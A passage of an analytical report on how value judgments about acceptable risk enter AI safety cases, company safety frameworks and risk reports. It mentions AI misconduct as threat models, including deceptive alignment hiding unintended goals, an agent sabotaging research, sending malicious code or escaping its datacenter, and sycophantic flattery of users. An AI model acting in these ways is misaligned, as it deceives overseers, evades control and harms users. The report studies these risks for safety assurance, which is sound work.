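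The developer then specifies the unacceptable outcomes by replacing the claim about catastrophe with more concrete ones. Goal G02 in the diagram is that all the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, will remain on the developer's servers. A later goal, G07, is that outsiders will not steal the weights without meaningful help from AI systems. Both goals are factual claims and contain no evaluative words, but someone chose them, like the failure rates in the control-system diagram, by judging what would be unacceptable.

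Defining a catastrophe involves at least three value judgments. One is how severe a harm has to be. If the threshold is thousands of deaths, a chatbot that contributes to 500 deaths a year, one at a time, might not count as one. Feakins and colleagues ask whether training a model toward the wrong goal becomes a hazardous event only when the damage would reach billions of dollars, and who decides this. They also mention sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, which can amplify bias or harm users psychologically without causing a catastrophe.

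The framework also treats an AI as the cause of a catastrophe only if the catastrophe "would have been unlikely to occur" without the AI's direct involvement. Suppose a terrorist group has a 60% chance of carrying out an attack alone and a 90% chance with a model's help. The attack was already likely, so under this definition the model would not have caused it, even though it raised the probability by 30 percentage points. Someone could defend this definition as a way to decide what a developer is responsible for, but people exposed to the attack might reasonably want the added risk to count.

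The third judgment is the probability. The 0.1% figure is only an example, but it is loose by the standards of other industries. If the deployment window were a year, it would allow a catastrophe once in 1,000 years, five times as often as HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people at a major industrial site. The comparison shows that a developer would need reasons for choosing 0.1%, though not that the figure is wrong, since HSE's limit may not suit other kinds of risk.

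A limit on the risk from each deployment also does little to limit the total risk. If ten developers each had four deployments a year, and each deployment carried an independent 0.1% risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year would be about 3.9%. The plant with 300 hazards has the same problem, but here no single company is responsible for the total.

Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators set lower thresholds for worse outcomes. They point to an aviation matrix with five levels each of severity and likelihood, and suggest that the severity levels in one for AI might run from 10 to 100 deaths at the lowest to "total human disempowerment" at the highest. This helps with the first judgment, because smaller harms would get their own limits. A regulator would still have to decide which combinations of severity and likelihood are unacceptable.

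### Who accepts the remaining risk

The top goal in the example by Feakins and colleagues does not include a level of risk. Taken literally, "does not lead to catastrophic impact" is a prediction that no evidence about training or monitoring could make certain, so a reader has to add something like "with a low enough probability". The argument covers two hazardous events: deceptive alignment, in which a model hides goals that its developer did not intend, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, it includes controls during development, during deployment and afterwards.

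Feakins and colleagues write that regulators, users and developers need to decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate. But in their worked example of risk reduction, a single "risk owner" makes the decision. The developer trains a model on human ratings of its answers, partly so that it will refuse to help with weapons. This training can also make the model more sycophantic, and the risk owner may choose to accept that. Users would receive the flattering but bad advice, yet the example does not include asking them. A reviewer using a goal structure that starts from "catastrophic impact" would have no reason to notice this trade-off, since flattery is not a catastrophe.

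They also raise a difficulty about very large harms. If a model has even a tiny chance of causing human extinction, the severity seems infinite, so multiplying probability by severity gives an infinite risk. They suggest that the ALARP principle eases the problem, because its test of gross disproportion lets a risk owner stop reducing the risk at some point.

This does not seem to work if the severity is infinite. Any reduction in the probability would then be worth an infinite amount, and no finite sacrifice could be disproportionate to it, including never releasing the model. ALARP can permit a release only after somebody has given extinction a finite weight, which is a value judgment and probably the largest one in the safety case.

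### Where value premises go in CAE

CAE has no context element, so a value premise has to go somewhere else. In the version that Buhl and colleagues use, a side-claim is a good place for it. An author who breaks a claim into smaller ones must add a side-claim explaining why the smaller claims are adequate, unless they logically imply the larger one. Unlike a GSN justification, a side-claim can have evidence beneath it.

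Goemans and colleagues use this well near the top of their template. They divide an AI system's overall risk into domains, such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and add side-claim C1.X, that this division is adequate. They explain that C1.X means both that the developer has identified all the major domains and that risks which are acceptable separately are also acceptable together. The second point is the premise about total risk that the control-system diagram lacked. They expect developers to support C1.X mainly with third-party assessments, including some by governments.

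Most of the side-claims further down are about whether a list is complete, and Goemans and colleagues leave several as unsupported assumptions. One, C2.x, is that conventional and novel attacks together cover all the cyberattacks that matter. They call this logically true because they treat the two as opposites. But in their appendix they define conventional attacks as using techniques that are "well-understood and currently observed", and novel ones as using "currently unknown methods". An attack that researchers have described but nobody has yet carried out belongs to neither group. The side-claim is therefore false under the template's own definitions, and the argument doesn't cover the people such an attack would harm.

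The appendix's definitions also determine which harms count. Its definition of cyber risk is broad enough to include interference with a person's fundamental rights, but it defines "uplift" as raising an attacker to the level of a more skilled type of attacker. A criminal who uses a model to send ten times as many fraudulent messages, none of them cleverer than before, does more harm but receives no uplift under this definition. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this gap and list larger and more frequent attacks as a subject for further research.

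The phrase "unacceptable outcomes" changes in a similar way in the debate sketch. The sketch is about an AI agent that does AI research inside a sealed datacenter. During training, two AI systems debate the answer to a question, a simulated human judge picks the winner, and both systems learn from the result. Buhl and colleagues argue that this training would make the agent honest except in a small fraction of cases, that further training would keep it that way, and that the remaining errors could not cause an unacceptable outcome.

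The last step of the safety case divides unacceptable outcomes into three threats: sabotaging research, sending out malicious code and escaping from the datacenter. Side-claim C2X.1 is that these are all the relevant failures, and the proposed evidence is threat modeling with expert advice. Security experts can judge whether an agent confined to a datacenter has other ways of causing harm, but they can't determine from this expertise which harms are unacceptable. The list also leaves out harm from correct work. An agent that honestly solved a research problem could speed up the development of a dangerous technology, and this would count as a success under the safety case.

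The calculation also depends on which outcomes count as unacceptable. Buhl and colleagues use Z for the smallest number of bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in one run and an average of 10 (1%) are bad. If the only unacceptable outcome is ruining the safety research on the company's next model, and this takes 50 bad actions, Z is 50 and the agent is well below it. If getting one false result past the company is also unacceptable, and this takes five bad actions, Z drops to five and the same agent fails. Its error rate would have to be well below 0.5%, so the developer would need much stronger evidence about the training.

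Two other judgments are in different parts of the sketch:

- **"Low-stakes".** The argument works only if a few bad decisions can do little damage. Buhl and colleagues define this in the prose as the possible loss before retraining being small compared with the total value at stake. Somebody has to say what has value and how small is small.
- **"Low enough".** Human judges make systematic errors, and the agent could learn from them. Buhl and colleagues record as a defeater, D6.1, that nobody knows what level of systematic error is "low enough".

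The defeater is the better place for the question, because a reader of the diagram can see that it is open. A defeater can still mix doubt about how much damage a given level of error does with doubt about how much damage is tolerable. Experiments might resolve the first doubt, but not the second.

Buhl and colleagues restrict the agent to research questions that do not involve value judgments, partly because they expect human judges to be less biased about these questions. This may make the agent easier to train, but the safety case still involves value judgments because the people who approve the agent have to decide what is unacceptable.

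### From the limit to the pass mark

The cyber template by Goemans and colleagues is specific enough to show how a limit determines the tests. Its main line of argument runs as follows:

1. **No unacceptable cyber risk (C1.1).** The claim has no number and no list of victims.
2. **Known kinds of attack pose no unacceptable risk (C2.1).** The developer lists "risk models", each combining an attacker, a method and a target, and has to test at least the easiest ones.
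3. **No uplift for a technical non-expert (C3.1).** The chosen example is a data analyst or engineer, with a budget of up to $1,000, who looks for and exploits weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, such as power or water systems. The model must not raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years' professional experience.
4. **Poor performance on two sets of tasks (C4.1 and C4.2).** One set is about finding weaknesses in software and the other about exploiting them. Both use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to recover a hidden string from a computer system. Each has a performance threshold.
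5. **The thresholds are adequate (C5.2).** Ideally, the developer finds out how non-experts and apprentices score without the model, using only an internet search.
6. **The result (C7.1).** The model scores below the threshold, and further claims say that the testers tried hard enough to bring out its abilities.

The third step introduces the acceptance criterion and moves the argument from acceptable risk to skill. It rests on the premise that a model poses no unacceptable risk of this kind if it cannot turn a non-expert into an apprentice. In side-claim C3.x, the developer is meant to justify the choice of risk models, for instance by citing authoritative third parties, but the template gives no reason for setting the threshold at an apprentice's level of skill.

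Invented scores show how much that line matters. Suppose that without the model, non-experts solve 20 of 100 tasks, apprentices solve 45, and practitioners, who have three to ten years' experience, solve 70. With the model, non-experts solve 55.

| What the limit rules out | Score that fails | Verdict on a score of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Any improvement for a non-expert | Above 20 | Fail |
| Raising a non-expert to an apprentice's level | 45 or more | Fail |
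| Raising a non-expert to a practitioner's level | 70 or more | Pass |

The model and the evidence are the same in all three rows. A developer who chose the last row could complete every other step of the argument honestly and conclude that there is no unacceptable risk.

Even the exact pass mark is unsettled. Goemans and colleagues give as a sample claim that the system "did not score higher" than the apprentice baseline, which would allow a score of exactly 45. Elsewhere they require that it not help an attacker perform "as well as" one of a higher tier, which would rule that score out. The larger difficulty is that apprentices vary. If the average apprentice solves 45 tasks but a quarter of them solve fewer than 35, a developer has to decide whose score to use. The lower figure would stop more dangerous models but also more harmless ones, so the choice depends on how serious each kind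 of error is, which is Rudner's problem again.

The limit also determines which evaluations count as evidence. Capture-the-flag exercises make sense if the aim is to stop unskilled people from breaking into a power station's computers. If the aim were to protect pensioners from fraud, the developer would have to test whether people believe messages written by the model. If the number of attacks mattered, the developer would have to measure how much time and money the model saves an attacker. A reviewer could learn little about the model's persuasiveness or these savings from capture-the-flag scores.

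How hard testers must try to bring out a model's abilities also depends on the limit. Goemans and colleagues would accept limited efforts when the attacker is unsophisticated, but want the best available methods when the attacker is a state. Excluding attacks by states from the scope of the safety case therefore also permits an easier test.

The template treats novel attacks differently, because nobody can list them in advance. The developer promises to watch for them after release, update the safety case and, if necessary, take the model offline. Goemans and colleagues add a defeater, which is that the harm may happen faster than anyone can respond. Relying on monitoring means accepting that some people may be harmed before the developer learns that an attack is possible. Accepting this risk might be reasonable if the model brings those people large benefits, but the template does not consider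 benefits.

### A threshold with no value

In the misuse case that Clymer and colleagues published in 2025, the developer may release the assistant only if its estimated risk is below a threshold, T, and must strengthen the safeguards or restrict access if the risk is about to exceed T later. The developer must first convert qualitative risk levels, perhaps from its own safety framework, into numbers. The paper gives no value for T and leaves open whether to measure harm in deaths, money or something else.

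Their model multiplies the expected number of attempts to cause harm by the chance of success and the damage from each success. It then subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant. Suppose there are 10 attempts a year, and a success would kill 1,000 people. Without the assistant, each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, and with it, 3 in 10,000:

- Expected deaths a year without the assistant: 10 × 0.0001 × 1,000 = 1
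- Expected deaths a year with the assistant: 10 × 0.0003 × 1,000 = 3
- Increase due to the assistant: 2

The assistant fails if T is one death a year and passes if T is five. If T is 2.5, the verdict depends on whether the limit applies to the increase or to the total. The model outputs the increase, so the assistant would pass. But the top claim is worded both as the assistant "does not pose risk" above T and as it "does not increase" risk above T, and a reader could take the second wording to be about the total.

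Limiting only the increase in risk assumes that the existing risk is an acceptable starting point. As more assistants come out, each developer could also count the risk from earlier ones as part of the background. Ten assistants that each added two deaths a year would all stay under a limit of 2.5, while the total rose from one to 21 deaths a year.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and lists reliance on comparators "without explicit thresholds" as a recurring feature of arguments for acceptability. It points out that developers often compare an AI system with existing human or automated systems that nobody formally certified. Like the European airspace study, such a comparison assumes that the existing level of safety was good enough.

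Measured by expected deaths, a 1% chance of killing 1,000 people is also equal to killing 10 people for certain. Someone with a special aversion to large disasters would reject that. The 2024 framework's lower thresholds for worse outcomes could reflect this aversion, which a single T for expected harm cannot do.

### Reasons for leaving the limit open

One reason Goemans and colleagues give for not setting a limit is that acceptable risk depends on the benefits of AI as well as its dangers, which makes setting the threshold "a normative exercise beyond the scope of this paper". Their method relies on someone else having already weighed the benefits against the risks.

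The decision about acceptable risk does belong to somebody with more standing than a template writer or a developer. But a company that cites HSE can name the body, the document and the number, while the template contains only an assumption that a similar decision exists.

In practice, whoever fills in the template sets a limit on acceptable risk by choosing an attacker, a target and a pass mark, even if they don't call it a limit. If a government later capped the number of deaths frontier AI may cause each year, a developer could not check a completed template against that cap, because no step converts levels of skill into deaths.

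Their other reason is that the science is immature. They argue that nobody can reliably evaluate a quantitative risk threshold for frontier AI, and that attaching one to test results would suggest rigor that does not exist. They consider a qualitative threshold the "most intellectually honest" choice, but admit that it leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

This is a good reason not to claim that a model's risk is, say, one in 100,000, but a weaker reason not to state the limit. Someone can decide that a one-in-1,000 chance of thousands of deaths is too high without knowing how to measure that chance for a particular model. If nobody can measure it, the developer has not shown that the risk is below the limit. Goemans and colleagues could reply that a limit nobody can test would either block every model or encourage developers to invent estimates. That danger is real, but an author can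 avoid it by stating a precise qualitative limit that specifies the harms, the people and the comparison it covers.

In the 2025 misuse case, Clymer and colleagues take the opposite view of numbers. They call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but think that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. Giving T a number lets a critic attack it directly, but its apparent precision may distract the critic from the judgments built into the method, such as counting expected harm and ignoring the existing risk.

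Another reason to leave T blank is that Clymer and colleagues intend their argument to work for many kinds of harm, and no single number would suit them all. This is fair for a template, as long as the blank is obvious and nobody assumes that filling it in justifies the value chosen. Their diagram of claims has places for evidence that the testers were competent and that the estimates were cautious, but none for evidence that T is acceptable. When they reach the claim that the forecast risk is below the threshold, they write that the rest "follows from the definition of the risk threshold".

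Leaving the limit open also allows a developer to choose it after seeing the test results. In the standard process that Ziosi and colleagues describe, an organization sets its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before it analyzes any risks, and later compares the results with those criteria. Goemans and colleagues worry that commercial pressure may lead evaluators to choose tasks that the model does badly on. The same pressure applies to the choice of limit. A developer who sees a score of 55 before choosing between limits of 45 and 70 has an obvious reason to prefer 70, and a reviewer who receives only the finished argument cannot tell whether the score or the limit came first unless the developer recorded the limit before running the tests.

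## Company safety frameworks and risk reports as the source of limits

A developer can publish its limit before testing to show that it chose the limit without seeing the results. The natural place to publish it is the developer's safety framework, its policy for assessing and managing the most severe risks from its models. Twelve developers published such frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Where no regulator supplies an acceptance criterion, a safety case for a frontier model will probably cite the developer's framework or a risk report that applies the framework to particular models.

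### Capability thresholds and risk limits

Most of the thresholds in these frameworks are capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. A risk limit describes how much expected harm a developer may cause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four capability thresholds. A model would cross one of them if it could:

- significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons of a known kind
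- replace the scarce experts whom a team would need to develop novel weapons of this sort
- carry out sabotage, inside an organization that relies on it, that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely
- automate the work of large research teams, or speed it up dramatically

This is version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026. Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2.

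Anthropic recommends that a developer whose model crosses a threshold make a "strong argument" for safety. At the first threshold, the argument has to show that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". The word "significantly" is the closest the policy comes to a risk limit here. Suppose a model raised a small group's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000. Reviewers who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about whether this increase is significant, because the chance has doubled but is still tiny.

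The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is more definite about severity, defining severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But OpenAI asks for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm and doesn't specify how small a chance is sufficient. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also uses capability thresholds, called "critical capability levels", at which a model might pose a heightened risk of severe harm without precautions.

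A model's position relative to a threshold is a poor guide to its risk. In its *Risk Report* (2026) for February, Anthropic credited Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, with high levels of knowledge in biology and chemistry. Taking its safeguards into account, it rated the risk from known kinds of weapon as "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from novel weapons higher, as low "with substantial uncertainty", even though it judged the model not yet able to help a well-resourced team develop one. The higher rating makes sense because a novel weapon could do far more damage than COVID-19 did and nobody can predict the threat well. An author who defines "acceptable risk" as "below Anthropic's capability thresholds" would therefore be treating a trigger for further precautions as a limit on harm.

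### How "very low" became "low"

The risk reports do contain verdicts on risk. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was a trial run in October 2025. It assessed the danger that a misaligned model, one with aims its developer did not intend, would contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic has repeated the assessment several times since.

| Assessment | Main models | Verdict on misalignment |
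|---|---|---|
| Pilot report, October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | "very low, but not fully negligible" |
| Risk Report, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "very low but not negligible" |
| Separate update, 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| Risk Report, August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model | "low" |

Anthropic kept the same risk label for Mythos Preview even though the risk had gone up. In August it raised the label because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain, although The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes it as writing that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". Both decisions may have been reasonable, since a label can cover a range of risks and a cautious assessor should allow for uncertainty. But a reader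 can't check either decision without knowing where "very low" ends, which the labels alone don't show.

Anthropic asked one of its models to review a draft of the August assessment and gave it access to internal documents and messages. According to The Next Web, the model reported that the decision to raise the rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. They may have disagreed about how certain they had to be before writing "very low", which would be a real case of the problem Rudner described.

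Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) comes close to being a safety case. Its misalignment section makes eight numbered claims, including that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" and that the threat modeling is sufficient. The eight do not include a claim that a low risk is acceptable.

Anthropic's policy requires the company to explain, in a separate part of each report, whether benefits justify the risks. In February, Anthropic did this in two sentences. It wrote that the risks were low and that its work so far passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because this work kept the company in a position to do beneficial things. The report's examples include safety methods that other developers now use, advice to governments, and tools that more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous 28 days.

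This reasoning needs at least two value premises. One is that benefits to some people can outweigh a risk of catastrophe to others. Hansson would ask what the exposed people receive and whether they had any say. Nearly everyone is exposed to a global catastrophe, including people who will never use the company's models. The other premise is that the benefits of Anthropic remaining a leading developer count in favor of its models. Since these benefits depend on the company rather than on any particular model, the same two sentences could justify almost any model whose risk was low. Anthropic seems to recognize this, since it says the section on benefits may matter more to its case if the risks rise.

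The "overall" verdict also covers only the catastrophic risks that Anthropic has chosen to prioritize. The company mentions child safety, suicide and the encouragement of users' delusions as subjects of its other research. A safety case that cites "overall risk: low" for a chatbot would therefore not cover the risk that the chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm.

### Who decides

Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and how to respond to it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who choose some of the company's directors.

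Outsiders have reviewed parts of the reports. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined February's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. It found significant problems of rigor and judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion (*Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*). The review of the August misalignment section was more limited. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the report and describe their work as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact this review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

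Under the policy, outside reviewers say whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound, whether they disagree with its key claims and how the company could reduce the risks further. A reviewer who thinks that "low" is still too high could say so under disagreements, but the list has no specific item for this. However, Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate, for example through national regulation.

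### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy set a stricter standard. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the original version matched capability levels with safeguards meant to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, and committed the company to pause, whatever other developers did, if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. Anthropic dropped this commitment, arguing that if a careful developer paused alone, careless ones would set the pace, which could make the world less safe. The policy now allows the company to justify going ahead partly by its marginal risk, which is the risk its models add to those "unavoidably posed by other AI systems".

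An invented example shows how much depends on the baseline. Three developers have equally capable models, and an attacker needs only one of them. The first model to become available therefore does most of the damage:

| Models available | Yearly chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10% |
| One | 0.45% |
| Two | 0.50% |
| Three | 0.55% |

Suppose a developer may add at most 0.1 percentage points to this chance. If the baseline is a world that already has the other two models, each developer adds 0.05 points and stays within the limit. If the baseline is a world with no such models, each developer adds 0.35 points and exceeds it.

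The three marginal risks sum to 0.15 points, but together the models have raised the chance of a catastrophe by 0.45 points, so two thirds of the increase is missing from all three developers' assessments. Unlike the developers of the ten assistants in the previous section, these three could release their models on the same day, measure honestly and still leave most of the risk out.

Anthropic could fairly reply that the marginal figure is the relevant one for a single company's decision. If one of the three withdrew, the chance of a catastrophe would fall only from 0.55% to 0.50%, and the company might lose its ability to do safety research. But this assumes the other two would carry on regardless, and each of them could make the same argument about the rest. The other models are unavoidable only for a company acting alone. A government that could stop all three would compare 0.55% with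 0.10%. Choosing the smaller comparison therefore depends on the value premise that a company is responsible only for what would change if it alone stopped.

Anthropic places some restrictions on this kind of argument. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision, the board and the trust must approve the report. Each report must also discuss "absolute" risk. In February, Anthropic took this to mean the risk across the industry if every developer had similar models and practices, which would be 0.45 points in the example. If the company has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it promises to require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay the model if necessary. The same model could therefore face a stricter test if competitors were further behind.

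One of the capability thresholds instead uses a fixed baseline, such as a world with only the best AI models of 2023, to judge whether a model can replace scarce weapons experts. Progress by Anthropic's competitors can't make a model look safer by this measure. Authors who cite the policy for a baseline should therefore say which of these comparisons they are using.

### How the frameworks score on risk tolerance

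In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. The most relevant here is risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting a risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept.

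| Developer | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 17% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 54% | 39% |

Every developer scored below 25% on defining risk tolerance. The most common fault was subjective language, such as "severe" or "acceptable", without measurable conditions. Stelling and colleagues explain that a company without an explicit tolerance still sets one implicitly through the precautions it chooses, and that outsiders find an implicit tolerance hard to examine. An explicit tolerance also shows when a company later weakens its standards.

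Stelling and colleagues scored whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is, so a company could score well by clearly stating that it accepts a very high risk. They assigned the scores partly by judgment. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company has since rewritten, so the score doesn't describe the current version.

Still, the low scores on tolerance are not just a penalty for leaving out numbers, because one criterion requires only that a company define its tolerance "at least qualitatively". A description of a scenario would meet it. For example, a developer could write that it will not release a model that lets a person with no laboratory training make a nerve agent. Critics can dispute that limit and testers can check whether a model meets it, even though it includes no probability.

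The wording of a framework has some legal force in California. Stelling and colleagues report that a large developer can face a fine of up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although what counts as a violation is unclear. If a framework promises only "acceptable" risk, a violation would be hard to show.

### The case for qualitative limits

Anthropic's experience gives developers some reason to avoid numbers. Its first policy included a numerical safety buffer, meant to allow for a sixfold growth in the scale of its models. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that its evaluations in one area were not designed to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It relied on observation and rough predictions instead, so the number had made the policy look more exact than the company's methods were.

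Even capability thresholds can require a lot of judgment. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Estimating the probability of a catastrophe would require this judgment and others, such as how often people would misuse the model and whether the safeguards would hold.

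Anthropic also argues that it can't specify in advance which tests will show that a model is dangerous or which precautions will be enough, so it asks for a strong argument without prescribing the method. The company acknowledges the drawback that developers may differ greatly in what they consider a good risk assessment.

As with the templates, these are good reasons not to promise a measurement, but a company could still describe the outcomes it would refuse to risk.

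Ziosi and colleagues' April 2026 review treats setting risk criteria and deciding whether a risk is acceptable as separate steps, and identifies open problems in each. It sorts the problems by whether experts lack consensus, AI practice conflicts with established risk management, or companies have failed to do what everyone agrees on. The review offers no solutions, but its categories are useful here because a missing limit could belong in any of them. If nobody can estimate the chance of a catastrophe, the problem is a lack of scientific consensus. If a company picks capability thresholds before deciding how much risk to accept, it has departed from the usual order. If it could describe an intolerable outcome but hasn't, it only needs to write the description, and a reviewer can reasonably ask for it now.

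### What the EU Code asks developers to justify

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to manage "systemic" risks. According to Stelling and colleagues, a developer can demonstrate compliance by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and supplying a framework that meets the code's criteria.

The Code, as published in July 2025, requires a developer to define risk tiers for each systemic risk it identifies. The tiers must be measurable and refer to the model's capabilities, though they can also include estimates of risk. At least one tier must be one that the model has not yet reached. Except for four risks that the Code specifies, a developer may use a different criterion for risks that don't suit tiers. The developer must then describe how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable,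 and must leave a safety margin for uncertainty.

The Code also requires developers to justify their criteria by explaining how using the tiers ensures that the risks are acceptable. An argument that goes straight from "below the threshold" to "acceptably safe" lacks this premise. The requirement to consider overall risk also addresses the problem of the plant with 300 hazards.

However, the Code lets each developer choose the acceptable level of risk. A company could justify its tiers by showing that they predict danger accurately, while saying little about why that much danger is tolerable or who should decide. The duty to justify therefore achieves less if the EU's AI Office, which receives the frameworks, accepts this. An author who cites a framework written under the Code should check whether its justification explains why the danger is tolerable and who should decide, or only shows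 that the tiers are accurate.

### When a threshold changes

On May 26, 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The Next Web reports that the old threshold applied to AI that could "significantly help" the people who might build such weapons, while the new one applies to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to the August risk report, as The Next Web describes it, Anthropic's models may significantly help those people but do not meet the new threshold.

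A safety case might have the goal "The model is below Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons" and a context element that cites the policy without naming a version. In early May, an author could not have asserted this goal with any confidence about a model that might provide significant help. By June, the same author could assert it about the same model, with the same test results and an unchanged diagram.

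Anthropic says it changed the wording to "better track the threat model of concern", and the new wording may well do so. A threshold that a model crosses by summarizing published papers would not pick out dangerous models, and if would-be attackers lack specialists, the ability to replace one is what matters. But the revision also leaves some people less protected. If a team that already has a world-leading specialist uses a model to finish a weapon in two years instead of five, the model has helped a great deal without replacing a specialist, so the people whom that weapon might kill would have a reason to prefer the old wording.

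The new wording also changes what counts as evidence. Anthropic concluded that its later model Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the specialists. In an outside critique, MCNAIR points out that this decision rests mostly on human evaluations by perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. The group is small partly because of what the new wording asks. Many scientists can judge whether a model is helpful, but Anthropic estimates that only hundreds of people have the expertise that the model would have to replace.

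xAI has made a change similar to Anthropic's. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. Its Grok 4 model, released in July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests.

A developer may also revise a verdict because it has learned something new. Between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors tested its models. After discovering this, the company raised its February rating of chemical and biological weapons risk from "very low" to "low". A safety case that cites the February rating now contains a factual premise that Anthropic has withdrawn, and its author has to correct it.

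The revised weapons threshold needs different treatment because no fact about any model changed. An author can check whether the conclusion still holds under the old wording. If it does, the revision doesn't affect the argument. If it doesn't, the argument depends on the premise that significant help short of substitution is tolerable, and citing version 3.4 of the policy gives a reviewer no reason to believe that premise.

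## Argument patterns that state moral principles as claims

An author who puts the moral premise into the argument does not have to rely on a company's wording, which the company can change. *A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2023), by researchers at the University of York, presents a template for doing this. The template, called PRAISE (principles-based ethics assurance), is an argument pattern, a reusable GSN structure that people fill in for a particular system. Its top goal is that using the system will be ethically acceptable, and the goals beneath it state moral principles as claims that need support.

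Four of the principles come from medical ethics:

- Beneficence: the use of the system should benefit the people it affects.
- Non-maleficence: it should not cause them unjustified harm.
- Respect for human autonomy: it should respect their capacity to live by their own reasons.
- Justice: the distribution of benefits and risks among them should be fair.

A fifth principle, transparency, supports the other four.

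### How the pattern works

The top goal, labeled HG1, concerns the use of a system and not just its design, because use covers both. Nobody can make acceptable use of a system that its developers built unethically, and people can misuse one that they built well. Porter and colleagues illustrate the pattern with an imaginary robo-taxi service that takes passengers from a city's main railway station to places within a five-mile-wide area. Someone filling in the pattern for this service would work through it in this order:

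1. **Benefits.** List the groups that gain from the taxis. For each one, show what kind of benefit it gets, how likely the benefit is and how much it matters to that group. Show also that somebody will keep checking the benefits once the service is running.
2. **Harms.** Do the same for the groups at risk, including psychological, economic and environmental harm as well as crashes.
3. **Autonomy.** Show that the taxis do not unduly push people into choices or deceive them, and that they respond to features of the world that people would consider important. People should also be able to give or refuse consent, and to stop or avoid a taxi that malfunctions. Where asking everyone is not feasible, a trusted regulator can consent for them.
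4. **Justice.** Show that the resulting distribution of benefits, risks and constraints is fair to everyone affected.

At each step, other people need enough information to check the claims. Porter and colleagues borrow a standard for this from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that what people say in a cooperative conversation should be sufficient, truthful, relevant and clear. For example, if a bias made the taxis perform badly in certain places, investigators might need to know why the developer had chosen its training data.

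The first three modules each produce a matrix, a record of who gets what. This table condenses the three matrices for the robo-taxi, using Porter and colleagues' own examples:

| Group | Benefits | Remaining risks | Constraints on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Mobility, convenience, cheaper travel | Injury, anxiety, loss of privacy | A taxi might pick up a drunken party against a lone passenger's wishes |
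| Pedestrians and residents | Safer vehicles, cleaner air | Injury, biased software, filming by the taxis' cameras | The service might nudge their daily behavior |
| Human taxi drivers | None | Loss of work | No example |
| Developer and operator | Profit | Legal, financial and reputational damage | Not applicable |

Justice has priority in the structure because HG1 rests directly on the justice goal, JG1, while the goals about benefit, harm and autonomy support JG1. A service that distributes its benefits unfairly is therefore unacceptable, however large the total benefits are. JG1 also requires each of the three other goals to hold separately, so a service that endangers everybody is unacceptable even if the distribution is fair.

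### From the matrices to an agreement

Under JG1, the author has to deal with three further goals about the distribution as a whole.

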